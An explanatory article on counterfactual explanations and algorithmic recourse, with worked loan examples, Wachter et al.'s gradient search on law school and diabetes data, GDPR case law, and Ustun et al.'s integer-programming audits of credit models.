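# Counterfactual explanations as algorithmic recourse: how generators find the cheapest change that flips a classifier's decision

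## The cheapest change that turns a rejection into an approval

Algorithmic recourse is a field of machine learning research on people who have received an unwelcome decision from an automated system. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to decide which applicants to accept. A rejected applicant may want to know what would have had to be different for them to be accepted, and what they can do now to get accepted. Researchers call the algorithms that compute these answers generators.

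A counterfactual explanation states how a person's features would have had to differ for the decision to change. The idea comes from philosophy. On David Lewis's account, "if she had earned more, she would have got the loan" is true when she gets the loan in the possible world that is most like ours except that she earns more. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, credits Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with applying this account to machine learning in 2017. The machine learning version represents each world as a list of features and uses the distance between two lists to measure how alike the worlds are.

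In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) shifted the focus from explaining decisions to finding actions that change them. They defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model, and wrote the search for it as an optimisation problem that later papers repeat almost unchanged.

### The problem in symbols

A classifier takes a person's features, such as income, debt and age, and returns a decision. If each feature is an axis, each possible person is a point, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the classifier switches from one decision to the other. An action is a change to one or more features, so it moves the person to a new point. The generator looks for the cheapest move that ends on the approving side:

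minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The list x holds the person's current features. The action a lists the amount to add to each feature, with a zero for each feature that stays the same, so x + a is the person's new profile. The classifier is f, and +1 is the decision the person wants. The action set A(x) contains all the changes we assume this person can make. The cost function, cost(a; x), assigns a number to the difficulty of the action for someone who starts from x.

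Much of the judgement lies in deciding which changes A(x) permits. For an immutable feature, such as birthplace, the change must be zero. Some other features can change in only one direction. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and age only rises. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, also distinguish features that can change but that nobody can set directly. Their example is a credit score, which may rise when a person pays debts regularly.

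The cost function has fewer constraints. Ustun and colleagues require only that taking no action has zero cost and that enlarging an action never lowers its cost.

Solving the problem either finds the least costly change that flips the decision or proves that the person has no recourse within the action set. If a lender caps income growth at 5%, for example, the search may find no recourse for an applicant who would have been approved with a 6% rise. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits on features such as income. A generator may then recommend drastic changes, but these are easy to spot because they have high costs.

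*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes an alternative formulation, used by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, that drops the strict requirement on the decision and minimises a weighted sum of the cost and the shortfall from the desired output. The search is hard in general under either formulation. Karimi and colleagues collect results showing that it is NP-hard even for restricted cases such as neural networks or sums of decision trees, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time.

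### One applicant, worked by hand

With three features and a linear score, pencil and paper are enough. Take an invented loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, both in thousands, and no savings account. The bank computes

score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt + 0.5 × savings − 2

where savings is 1 for someone with a savings account and 0 for anyone else. It approves everyone who scores 0 or above. This applicant scores 2 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and needs one more point.

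Suppose that every 10 of extra income costs the applicant 1 unit of effort, every 4 of debt paid off also costs 1, and opening an account costs 0.5. Each unit of effort then adds 0.5 points through income, 0.4 through debt and 1 through the account. The account adds the most per unit, but the applicant can open it only once, for 0.5 points. Income is the next best, and earning 10 more adds the remaining 0.5 points. The cheapest action is therefore to open the account and earn 10 more, at a cost of 1.5.

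| What the applicant can change | Cheapest action | New profile | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Open account, income +10 | Income 50, debt 10, account | 1.5 |
| Everything but income | Open account, debt −5 | Income 40, debt 5, account | 1.75 |
| Everything but the account | Income +20 | Income 60, debt 10, no account | 2.0 |
| Debt only | Debt −10 | Income 40, debt 0, no account | 2.5 |

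Every restriction in the table raises the minimum cost, since removing options can never lower it. If only debt can change, the applicant has to clear all of it to reach a score of 0. With an income of 38 instead of 40, the applicant would still score −0.1 after paying off everything, so the problem would have no solution.

### How the measure of cost changes the advice

The bank's formula doesn't imply that efforts on separate features should simply add up. In the next example, the applicant can change only income and debt, not savings. The units are the same as above, so a change of 10 in income or 4 in debt counts as one unit.

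An L1 cost adds up the sizes of the changes. The lowest-cost action under it changes only the feature that adds the most to the score per unit, so the applicant raises income by 20, at a cost of 2, and leaves debt alone. An L2 cost is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because of the squaring, one large change counts for more than two moderate ones with the same total, so the lowest-cost action changes both features. It moves the applicant at a right angle to the decision boundary, changing each feature in proportion to what a unit of it adds to the score.

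For a linear score, *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed-form solution for the change with the smallest L2 distance. Each feature changes by its weight times the missing score, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The applicant is missing 1 point, and the weights per unit are 0.5 for more income and 0.4 for less debt, so the squared weights sum to 0.41. The formula gives 1.22 units more income and 0.98 units less debt, or about 12.2 more income and 3.9 less debt. The L2 distance of this change is 1.56, compared with 2 for changing income alone. Under L1, changing income alone is the smaller change, at 2 compared with 2.2.

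Researchers also use L0 and L∞. L0 counts the features that change, so 20 more of income, 200 more of income and full repayment of the debt all score the same. L∞ measures only the largest single change, and minimizing it here changes each feature by 1.11 units. Karimi and colleagues describe a measure from earlier work that combines all four, with weights that the practitioner sets.

The choice of units matters as much as the choice of norm. If both features are measured in thousands, minimizing the L1 cost leads to the opposite recommendation, which is to pay off 10 thousand of debt and leave income alone. This is because a thousand of debt moves the score twice as far as a thousand of income.

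Distances of this kind also miss some differences in effort. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, imagines a bank advising two people to earn $700 more a month, one on $8,000 and the other on $1,200. Any L1 or L2 distance assigns both changes the same value. Karimi and colleagues point out that distance is also symmetric, whereas saving $500 is harder than spending it.

### A different profile, or something to do

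For the invented applicant, a counterfactual explanation would describe a different state: "With an income of 50 and a savings account, you would have got the loan." A recommendation for recourse would describe what to do: "Open a savings account and raise your income by 10." Beretta shows that the two imply the same changes if no feature affects any other, because only one action then leads from the present profile to the new one, namely the difference between them.

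A counterfactual can also explain a decision without showing the person how to get a better one. Beretta's example is a student who fails a calculus exam after answering five of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. One explanation could be that the student would have passed by answering A to question 3 and B to question 6. That is true, but it doesn't help with next week's resit, for which the student needs to study derivatives and integrals. Karimi and colleagues describe a doctoral student from the Middle East who is denied a US visa. Students with similar records from other countries do get visas, so "had you been born elsewhere" is a realistic explanation, but no one can act on it.

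Ustun and colleagues observe that even when an explanation names an immutable feature, the person may still have a usable action that the method did not look for. They also caution that an action that flips the decision may not reveal the main reason for the rejection. The applicant's lack of a savings account contributes only half a point to the shortfall, but the easiest action includes opening one because that takes little effort.

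Many authors nonetheless treat "counterfactual explanation" and "recourse" as synonyms. Pawelczyk and colleagues say in a footnote that they do, as does Naggita (2026) in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*. O'Brien and Kim (2021), in *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*, treat recourse as an extension of counterfactual explanation that adds recommended actions. A method with "counterfactual" in its name may therefore be a recourse method, so readers have to check whether it has an action set.

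Validity and sparsity are two of three recurring standards for judging the output, whether it is called a counterfactual explanation or algorithmic recourse. A recommendation is valid if the changed features receive the desired decision. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing generators, reports validity as the share of people for whom a method finds a change that works. A recommendation is sparser if it changes fewer features. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, gives the usual argument for sparsity, that people understand shorter explanations more easily, but Karimi and colleagues note that not everyone accepts sparser advice as better.

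Plausibility is how closely the recommended values resemble those of real people. Karimi and colleagues find that researchers enforce it in several ways. The mildest is to keep each feature within its permitted range. A stricter one is to require a profile where the data are dense. Some methods accept only profiles that match or resemble an actual or typical person.

These standards conflict with one another and with minimizing cost. The applicant's lowest-cost action changes two features and costs 1.5, while the best single-feature action costs 2.0, so preferring sparsity adds 0.5 to the cost. If nearly everyone in the bank's records who earns 60 also has a savings account, the single-feature action is also less plausible. Plausibility differs from feasibility, because a person may be able to reach a combination of features that is very rare in the classifier's training data, where its output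 is less trustworthy.

### The same mathematics as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that resembles ordinary data but is misclassified by a model, usually because someone altered it to cause the error. In a well-known case, an image classifier labels a turtle figurine as a rifle. An attacker finds such an input by looking for a small change that flips the model's output, which is the same problem a recourse generator solves.

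Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with two standard attacks on locally linear models, and proved that for certain settings the method and the attacks produce exactly the same point. One of the attacks, DeepFool, multiplies the gradient of the score by the negative of the score and divides by the gradient's squared length. For the applicant, with income and debt in units of effort, that gives 12.2 more income and 3.9 less debt, the same as the L2 recommendation.

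Researchers disagree about whether and how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and her co-authors called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but noted that attackers use other distance measures and often produce unrealistic inputs. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that the two are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the features mean to people. They hold that a person can make sense of "10 more of income" but not of a list of altered pixel values.

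Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer. Counterfactual explanations still exist for this classifier, because one can find the nearest input that it would classify differently, but adversarial examples do not, because it misclassifies none of these inputs. Misclassification must therefore be part of the definition of an adversarial example. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different output, whether or not that output is correct, and an adversarial example as any sufficiently close input with a different output that is wrong.

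He adds a smaller difference, which is that closeness matters more for explanations than for attacks. An attack that changes slightly more than necessary still works, but an explanation that does so may include an irrelevant change, such as a change of gender, and make it look like a cause. In his loan example, a woman learns that she would get the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. She could also get it by declaring two more pets than she owns. The explanation and the attack both change meaningful features, which counts against Browne and Swift's view.

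Freiesleben's argument settles the definition, but a generator can't apply it, because the optimisation problem includes the classifier's output and not the correct answer for the new profile. If the applicant opens the savings account, earns 10 more and remains as likely to default as before, the approval is a mistake. If the new profile also counts as close to the old one, the recommendation was an adversarial example that the applicant carried out in good faith. Whether recourse improves a person's real prospects or only their score depends on how well the bank's formula tracks repayment, and an easier action isn't evidence either way.

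### One person, one model, one optimisation

In this literature, an agent is a person who seeks a better decision. A single-agent generator solves a new optimisation problem for each person and ignores everyone else who may act. Naggita stresses that most generators must repeat this optimisation for every new applicant, which takes a lot of computation, whereas a model trained on past cases can produce recommendations without it. O'Brien and Kim stress the often unstated assumption that only the effect of a person's action on that person's own evaluation counts.

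*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) describes the classical setting as one individual facing one provider with a fixed decision model. According to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), the vast majority of work on explanations and causal recourse had been limited to single-agent settings.

The applicant's answer of 1.5 depends on four assumptions of this setting, and generators differ mainly in which ones they are designed to relax.

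- Are the costs known? The figure of 1 unit per 10 of income is an invention, and a salaried clerk and a freelancer with spare hours would not agree on it.
- Are the features independent? If a higher salary also lets the applicant pay down debt, 10 more of income raises the score by more than half a point, and a smaller raise would have been enough.
- Will the model stay the same? The cheapest action stops exactly at a score of 0. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant is saving and the constant moves from −2 to −2.1, the finished profile scores −0.1 and the bank rejects it.
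- Are there no rivals? The bank in the example lends to everyone who reaches 0. If it has money for one more loan and two applicants follow the same advice, one of them will have spent 1.5 units of effort and still have no loan.

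## Gradient search: the law school and diabetes examples of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

The invented applicant's cheapest action was easy to find because the bank's score was a weighted sum. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a search that also works on neural networks. It reuses the procedure that trains them.

A neural network passes a person's features through layers of simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training the data stay fixed, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. At each step it computes the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights downhill. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the person's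 features, so as to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered profile, f(x′) is the model's numerical score for it, and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises the gap between f(x′) and y′. The second is the distance between the original and altered profiles, and λ sets how much weight the first term gets relative to the second.

1. Start x′ at random values, with a small λ.
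2. Compute the gradient with respect to x′ and take a step downhill. Repeat until the total stops falling.
3. If f(x′) is still too far from y′, raise λ and go on from there.
4. Start again from other random values, and keep the best result of all the runs.

Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, for the downhill steps, but report that any optimiser that could train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

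### What raising λ does

The earlier L1 example of the loan applicant shows why λ has to rise. Only income and debt can change, and the applicant has to get from −1 to 0.

| λ | Best change | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −1 |
| 10 | Income +18 | −0.1 |
| 100 | Income +19.8 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | Income +19.98 | −0.001 |

With λ at 1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best solution is to leave the input unchanged. Each tenfold increase in λ then cuts the remaining shortfall to a tenth, but no finite λ removes it. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so it flattens out near the target, where the last bit of extra income would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty. In theory, Wachter and colleagues avoid this by maximising over λ while minimising over x′, which makes the penalty for any miss infinite, but in practice they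 stop when the score is close enough.

A result that falls just short of the threshold is good enough for an explanation but may not be for advice. An applicant who stopped at an income of 59.8 would score −0.01, and the bank would reject the application. Anyone who uses this search for recourse should therefore aim slightly past the threshold or check the final profile against the actual decision.

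The search also needs the model's gradients, so whoever computes the explanation must be able to differentiate the model. The person who receives the explanation still can't see inside the model, which is the "black box" of the paper's title. Wachter and colleagues expected firms to compute explanations themselves or to offer outside auditors an interface for requesting them.

### Why restarts help and still guarantee nothing

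With a linear score, this objective has a single minimum, which the search reaches from any starting point. A neural network's score can rise and fall many times as one feature grows. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues draw such a curve for a single feature and ask what value would bring the score down to −10. They first try straight-line approximations, which were then a common way to explain complex models. One line gives a value where the true score is 91.5, and another gives a value at a local peak. The correct value is 2.15, which a search on the curve itself can find.

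Gradient search does better than a single straight line because it recomputes the slope after every step. But it only goes downhill, so it stops at the first local minimum, a point from which no small step is an improvement. There may be a lower minimum on the other side of a ridge. Suppose the bank's new model approves people who earn over 60 and people who have cleared their debts, but gives lower scores to the profiles in between. A search that starts among the high earners will stop at the edge of that group, even if paying off the debt would be a smaller change.

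Random restarts make it more likely that at least one run leads to the smallest change that flips the decision. They can't prove that the smallest change found is the smallest possible, and a person may still have recourse even if every run fails. Wachter and colleagues also suggest offering the different local minima as a set of alternatives. Later generators are designed to produce such sets.

### A distance that ignores the millionaire

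Everything so far depends on d. Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance in which each feature's change is divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. With incomes of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, the median is 40, the gaps are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and the MAD is 5. If the last person earns 500 instead of 50, the largest gap becomes 460 but the MAD is still 5, so it is robust to outliers. The standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, jumps from about 7 to 185, and dividing by it would make a raise of 10 look trivial for everyone in the data.

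Dividing by the spread puts features on a common scale, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The L1 sum favours changing few features, which is why only income rose in the loan applicant's counterfactual. If more than half of the people share a value, as they might for owning a savings account, the MAD is zero and the division fails. A yes-or-no feature therefore often needs a different scale.

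### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on data about American law students. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict first-year grades from three features: earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. Fairness researchers often use this dataset because models trained on it tend to be biased against Black students. The predictions were scaled so that 0 was average. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues searched for the nearest profile with a prediction of 0.

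The first distance was squared L2 in raw units. The resulting counterfactuals kept GPA within 0.2 of its true value and the exam score within 0.1. They relied almost entirely on changing race, which was set to 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. None of these values is meaningful, and rounding them could produce a profile that no longer gets the target score.

Wachter and colleagues solved this by clamping race. They ran the search twice for each student, once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, and kept whichever answer was closer to the original profile. For the loan applicant, clamping would mean one search without a savings account and one with it. The best action would cost 2.0 without the account and 1.5 with it, so the generator would choose the second. Clamping many features takes a lot of computing time, because each combination of values needs its own search and ten yes-or-no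 features already have 1,024 combinations.

The table gives the clamped results as GPA / LSAT. In every one of them race is white.

| Student | Predicted score | Real profile | Plain L2 | Normalised L2 | Normalised L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 3.1 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 38.4 | 3.0 / 34.0 | 3.1 / 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 3.7 / 48.0 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.5 / 33.1 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
| 3, Black | −0.77 | 3.3 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 28.9 | 3.4 / 33.4 | 3.3 / 33.5 |
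| 4, Black | −0.83 | 2.4 / 28.5 | 4.8 / 29.4 | 2.6 / 35.7 | 2.4 / 35.8 |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 2.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.9 / 34.1 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

Clamping race eliminated the fractional values but exposed a second problem. Plain L2 now changed GPA instead, which has a much smaller range than the exam score, and produced GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation brought the GPAs back within 0.2 of the real ones. The third distance, L1 divided by the MAD, changed only the exam score and, for the two Black students, race.

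Students 1 and 2 were already above average, so their counterfactuals describe how to do worse. Student 2 would have had an average prediction with an LSAT score of 32.4 instead of 48. This explains what the prediction depended on, but it isn't useful as advice.

The results for students 3 and 4 show that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Race stays the same in the other three results, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the features a decision depends on. They also say that counterfactuals can't supply the statistics needed to test a whole model for bias.

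### Diabetes risk

The second experiment used records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network took eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a diabetes risk between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues searched for the nearest profile with a risk of 0.5, using the L1 distance scaled by the MAD. They limited each variable to the range found in the training data, which prevents out-of-range values like a grade average of 8.4.

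Wachter and colleagues give results for three women. The first would have had a risk of 0.51 if her insulin level, measured two hours into a glucose test, had been 154.3. The second would have had the same risk with an insulin level of 169.5, and the third with an insulin level of 160.5 and a blood glucose of 158.3. Each result is easy to understand because it mentions only one or two of the eight variables, and Wachter and colleagues compare these sentences to the warnings doctors already give about body mass index.

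The diabetes counterfactuals give incomplete guidance. They omit the woman's current insulin reading and risk, so on their own they don't show whether her insulin should rise or fall. She also can't set her insulin level directly. It depends on diet, weight, medication and many other factors, but the search treats it as something she can change independently. Wachter and colleagues defend doing without a causal model, partly because accurate ones are hard to build, but later work on causal recourse disputes this.

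### An explanation need not be advice

The objective contains a distance and a target but no action set, so it doesn't distinguish race from an exam score or stop a search from lowering someone's age. This omission affected students 3 and 4. One of the two clamped runs held race at 1, so the procedure searched for an exam score that would have been enough for each of them as a Black student. They could have used that answer, but the procedure discarded it because it kept only the closer of the two profiles.

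Holding race fixed from the start would have solved this, and Wachter and colleagues knew that some features can't change. They write that the choice of counterfactuals should consider the person's capabilities and how changeable each variable is, and they recommend giving people several counterfactuals. They left such restrictions out of the search itself because advice was only one of their three aims, along with helping people understand a decision and contest it.

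Counterfactuals that a person can't act on can be the most useful ones for contesting a decision. "If you were white, you would have had an average score" is strong grounds for a complaint, although Wachter and colleagues note that dependence on race doesn't by itself prove unlawful discrimination. A counterfactual can also direct someone to a mistake. A person can't check thousands of entries in a file, but if a counterfactual shows that the loan decision depended on a recorded debt of 10, and the debt was really 1, they know which entry to correct. Wachter and colleagues cite this use to justify their L1 distance, which is a reasonable measure of how unlikely a given set of errors is if the errors are independent and mostly small.

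They were cautious about the third aim because a counterfactual guides future behaviour only if the model stays much the same. They suggested that a firm could freeze the model for each person, or promise by contract to approve anyone who met the stated terms within a set period. Either measure would protect the loan applicant from the retraining that moved the bank's constant to −2.1.

### The legal motive

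Wachter and colleagues wrote for both lawyers and programmers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was about to take effect in 2018, and scholars disagreed about whether it gave people a right to have automated decisions explained. Article 22 covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, it generally gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which isn't binding.

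Wachter and colleagues concluded from this that no binding right to an explanation existed. On their reading, a firm could satisfy Articles 13 to 15 by giving everyone the same general overview, much like a privacy notice. They also saw practical obstacles to creating such a right, since complex models are hard to explain to lay people and firms want to protect trade secrets. A counterfactual largely avoids both problems because it states a few facts about one person and reveals little about the model. They proposed that firms give one to anyone who asks, regardless of whether the decision was favourable or involved a human.

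The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since read the law more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested her credit was very good and refused to add more, citing trade secrecy.

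The judges held that Article 15, which is binding, gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. If it invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not settle the matter in advance with a general exemption for trade secrets.

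Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to the 2017 proposal. The Court of Justice wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell the person the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss banking law commentary from CDBF, calls this a good method and refers readers to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

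The passage gives the Austrian court an option but doesn't require anyone to provide counterfactuals, and that option doesn't appear in the formal ruling at the end of the judgment. The passage doesn't require the smallest change. It also doesn't require a change that the person could make, and this fits the purpose the judges gave for the right, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. A counterfactual about being white might therefore satisfy the law. European law now offers support for counterfactual explanations, but this judgment creates no right to recourse.

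The text of the GDPR may also change. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package includes changes to Article 22, which determines the decisions that this right covers. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to drop those changes. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations over the final text were still to come.

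Who picks the explanation is a harder problem. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, also take paragraph 62 to mean counterfactual explanations, and they warn that a company with sole access to its model can choose the ones that make it look good. Neither the customer nor an outside observer could easily tell. The law school results show how much choice a company could have. One network gave student 3 three different answers under three distances, and a rule that kept race fixed would have given a fourth, which would have shown no sign that race had played any part. All four could be true statements about the model. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, inspect the model and produce the explanations to a common standard.

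## Integer programming: the credit scoring audits of Ustun, Spangher and Liu

Gradient search can stop at a change that isn't the cheapest, and a failed search doesn't show that a person has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues solved both problems for linear classifiers. Their generator lists the allowed changes to each feature and uses an integer programming solver, software that finds the best whole-number solution under linear constraints. The solver returns either the cheapest combination of allowed changes that flips the decision or a proof that no combination does.

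### The program in full

For every feature j that the person can change, the generator lists the allowed changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on, and computes the cost cⱼₖ of each one in advance. The program is then:

minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ

subject to Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ ≥ −(current score)

aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ for each changeable feature j

uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for each changeable feature j

uⱼ and vⱼₖ are each 0 or 1

The u's and v's are binary variables: vⱼₖ is 1 if feature j takes the kth change on its list, and uⱼ is 1 if the feature stays as it is. The first constraint uses the model's weights wⱼ to force the score over the decision boundary. The second converts the v's into the amount each feature changes, and the third ensures that exactly one variable per feature is 1. The costs are computed beforehand and enter the program as constants, so the program stays linear even if the cost function is nonlinear or discontinuous.

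The lists of allowed changes capture most limits on what a person can do. An immutable feature has no list. A feature that can only rise has a list of increases, which is empty for someone already at the highest value. The list for the number of credit cards contains only whole numbers, so the generator never proposes a fractional number of cards.

Limits that link several features need their own constraints. To let a person change at most one feature in a group S, the generator adds Σ(1 − uⱼ) ≤ 1, summed over the features in S. If a dataset stores marital status as two yes-or-no columns, "married" and "single", another constraint requires the new values to add up to 1.

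For the invented loan applicant, take a grid on which income can stay or rise by 10 or 20, debt can stay or fall by 5 or 10, and the savings account can stay closed or open. The applicant's score is −1, so the boundary constraint is

0.05 × income change − 0.1 × debt change + 0.5 × account change ≥ 1

The grid has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and 14 of them satisfy the constraint. Of these, opening the account and earning 10 more has the lowest cost, 1.5, which matches the calculation by hand.

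Real grids are too large to check one combination at a time. In one of Ustun and colleagues' datasets, eight changeable features give up to about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations. A solver fixes some of the switches and lets the others take fractional values, which quickly gives a lower limit on the cost of every combination that shares the fixed switches. If that limit is higher than the cost of an action the solver has already found, it discards all of those combinations. Ustun and colleagues report that CPLEX, a commercial solver, finished each person's problem in under 0.1 seconds.

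### Running the solver again to get a flipset

One cheapest action may not suit the applicant, so Ustun and colleagues produce a flipset, a list of alternative minimal-cost actions that each flip the decision. After each solution, their procedure adds a constraint that excludes the combination of features it has just used, and solves again. If S is that combination and d is the number of changeable features, the constraint is

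Σ uⱼ over features outside S + Σ (1 − uⱼ) over features in S ≤ d − 1

The left side reaches d only if the next action changes exactly the features in S. The procedure stops after finding a set number of actions, or when the solver proves that no feasible action remains.

| Round | Cheapest remaining action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open account, income +10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Open account, debt −5 | 1.75 |
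| 3 | Income +20 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Income +10, debt −5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Debt −10 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Open account, income +10, debt −5 | 2.75 |
| 7 | None | – |

The sixth item is the same as the first, plus an unnecessary repayment. The procedure allows this because it excludes only the exact combinations already listed, so a lender should delete any item that contains an earlier one. The fourth item's cost depends on the coarse grid. If income could rise by 19 and debt fall by 0.5, changing the same two features would flip the decision at a cost of 2.025, and the repayment would be negligible.

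On real data, changing an additional feature can make the other changes smaller. One flipset from Ustun and colleagues is for a credit card customer whose most recent payment was $0. A payment of $790 would flip the decision by itself, and so would a payment of $515 together with one more month of zero balance.

### Proof that nothing works

If the applicant can only open the account, the score rises to just −0.5 and the solver returns an infeasible result. The bank then knows that this person has no recourse within the action set. When no constraint links the features, anyone can check such a result by hand by adding up the largest gain available from each feature. If the total is too small to flip the decision, no other combination of changes can flip it.

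By the same reasoning, a coarse grid won't miss recourse that exists if it includes both ends of each feature's range, because the most helpful change to a feature is always at one end. Ustun and colleagues prove that the program is then infeasible exactly when the person has no recourse on the continuous range. The grid can still raise the cost. For costs proportional to straight-line distance, they show that the excess is at most the square root of the sum of squares of the largest gap in each feature's list of values. With the account excluded, the applicant's smallest L2 change on the grid is 1.60, compared with 1.56 when income and debt can take any value.

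Everyone has recourse under a linear model that uses only features everyone can change freely and approves at least some profiles. If the changeable features have limits, a single immutable feature can leave some people permanently without recourse.

### Costs in percentiles

The units of a distance can reverse its advice, as they did when thousands of debt competed with thousands of income. Ustun and colleagues avoid units by measuring each change against the population. They write Qⱼ(z) for the share of people whose value for feature j is at most z, and define the maximum percentile shift as

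cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

If the minimum cost of flipping someone's decision is 0.25, every action that flips it moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. This measure suits audits because one run with loose limits also gives the results for stricter ones. For example, if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles, anyone with a minimum cost above 0.5 would have no recourse. The measure suits advice less well because changing ten features by 20 percentiles each has the same cost as changing only one by 20.

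For flipsets they propose the total log-percentile shift:

cost = Σⱼ log[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ))]

The formula above inverts the fraction printed in the paper, which would give every upward move a negative cost. The inverted fraction divides the share of people above the old value by the share above the new one. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th costs log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. The difference reflects the idea that progress is harder near the top.

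The inverted formula still needs two corrections. It gives negative costs to decreases, such as paying off debt, but taking the absolute value would fix this. It also gives an infinite cost to opening a savings account, because that moves the applicant to the feature's highest value, where nobody is above them, so software has to cap the percentile just below 1. Both percentile costs also assume that a percentile of income is as hard to gain as a percentile of any other feature, unless an expert supplies weights.

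### Three audits of credit models

To audit a model, Ustun and colleagues solve the program for each person in a sample whom the model rejects. They report the share of people with recourse and the distribution of the smallest changes needed, here measured by the maximum percentile shift. All three of their audits used logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability.

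The first audit used data on 30,000 credit card customers, each described by 16 features, and the models predicted who would default on an upcoming payment. Customers could change their spending and payments and raise their education level, but they couldn't change their age, marital status or history of overdue payments. Ustun and colleagues trained models with nine strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty on the total size of the weights. A strong penalty sets many weights to zero, so the model uses fewer features.

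The strength of the penalty affected accuracy little but recourse a lot. With weak penalties, every rejected customer had recourse. Stronger penalties removed features that customers could change, and some customers lost all recourse. Among those who still had it, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Ustun and colleagues don't claim that regularisation has this effect in general. They traced the lack of recourse to one immutable feature, whether the customer had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with whether the customer had defaulted recently.

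The second audit used data on 150,000 borrowers, with 10 features each, to predict financial distress within two years. Every feature except age and number of dependents could change. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and the other on the 98,120 of them who were at least 35, to imitate the shortage of young adults in real lending data. They set both thresholds to approve 10% of people and took the percentiles from the remaining 37,500 borrowers. Among young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The differences were smaller in other age groups. The approval rate, action set and cost function were the same for both models, so the gap came from the missing training data.

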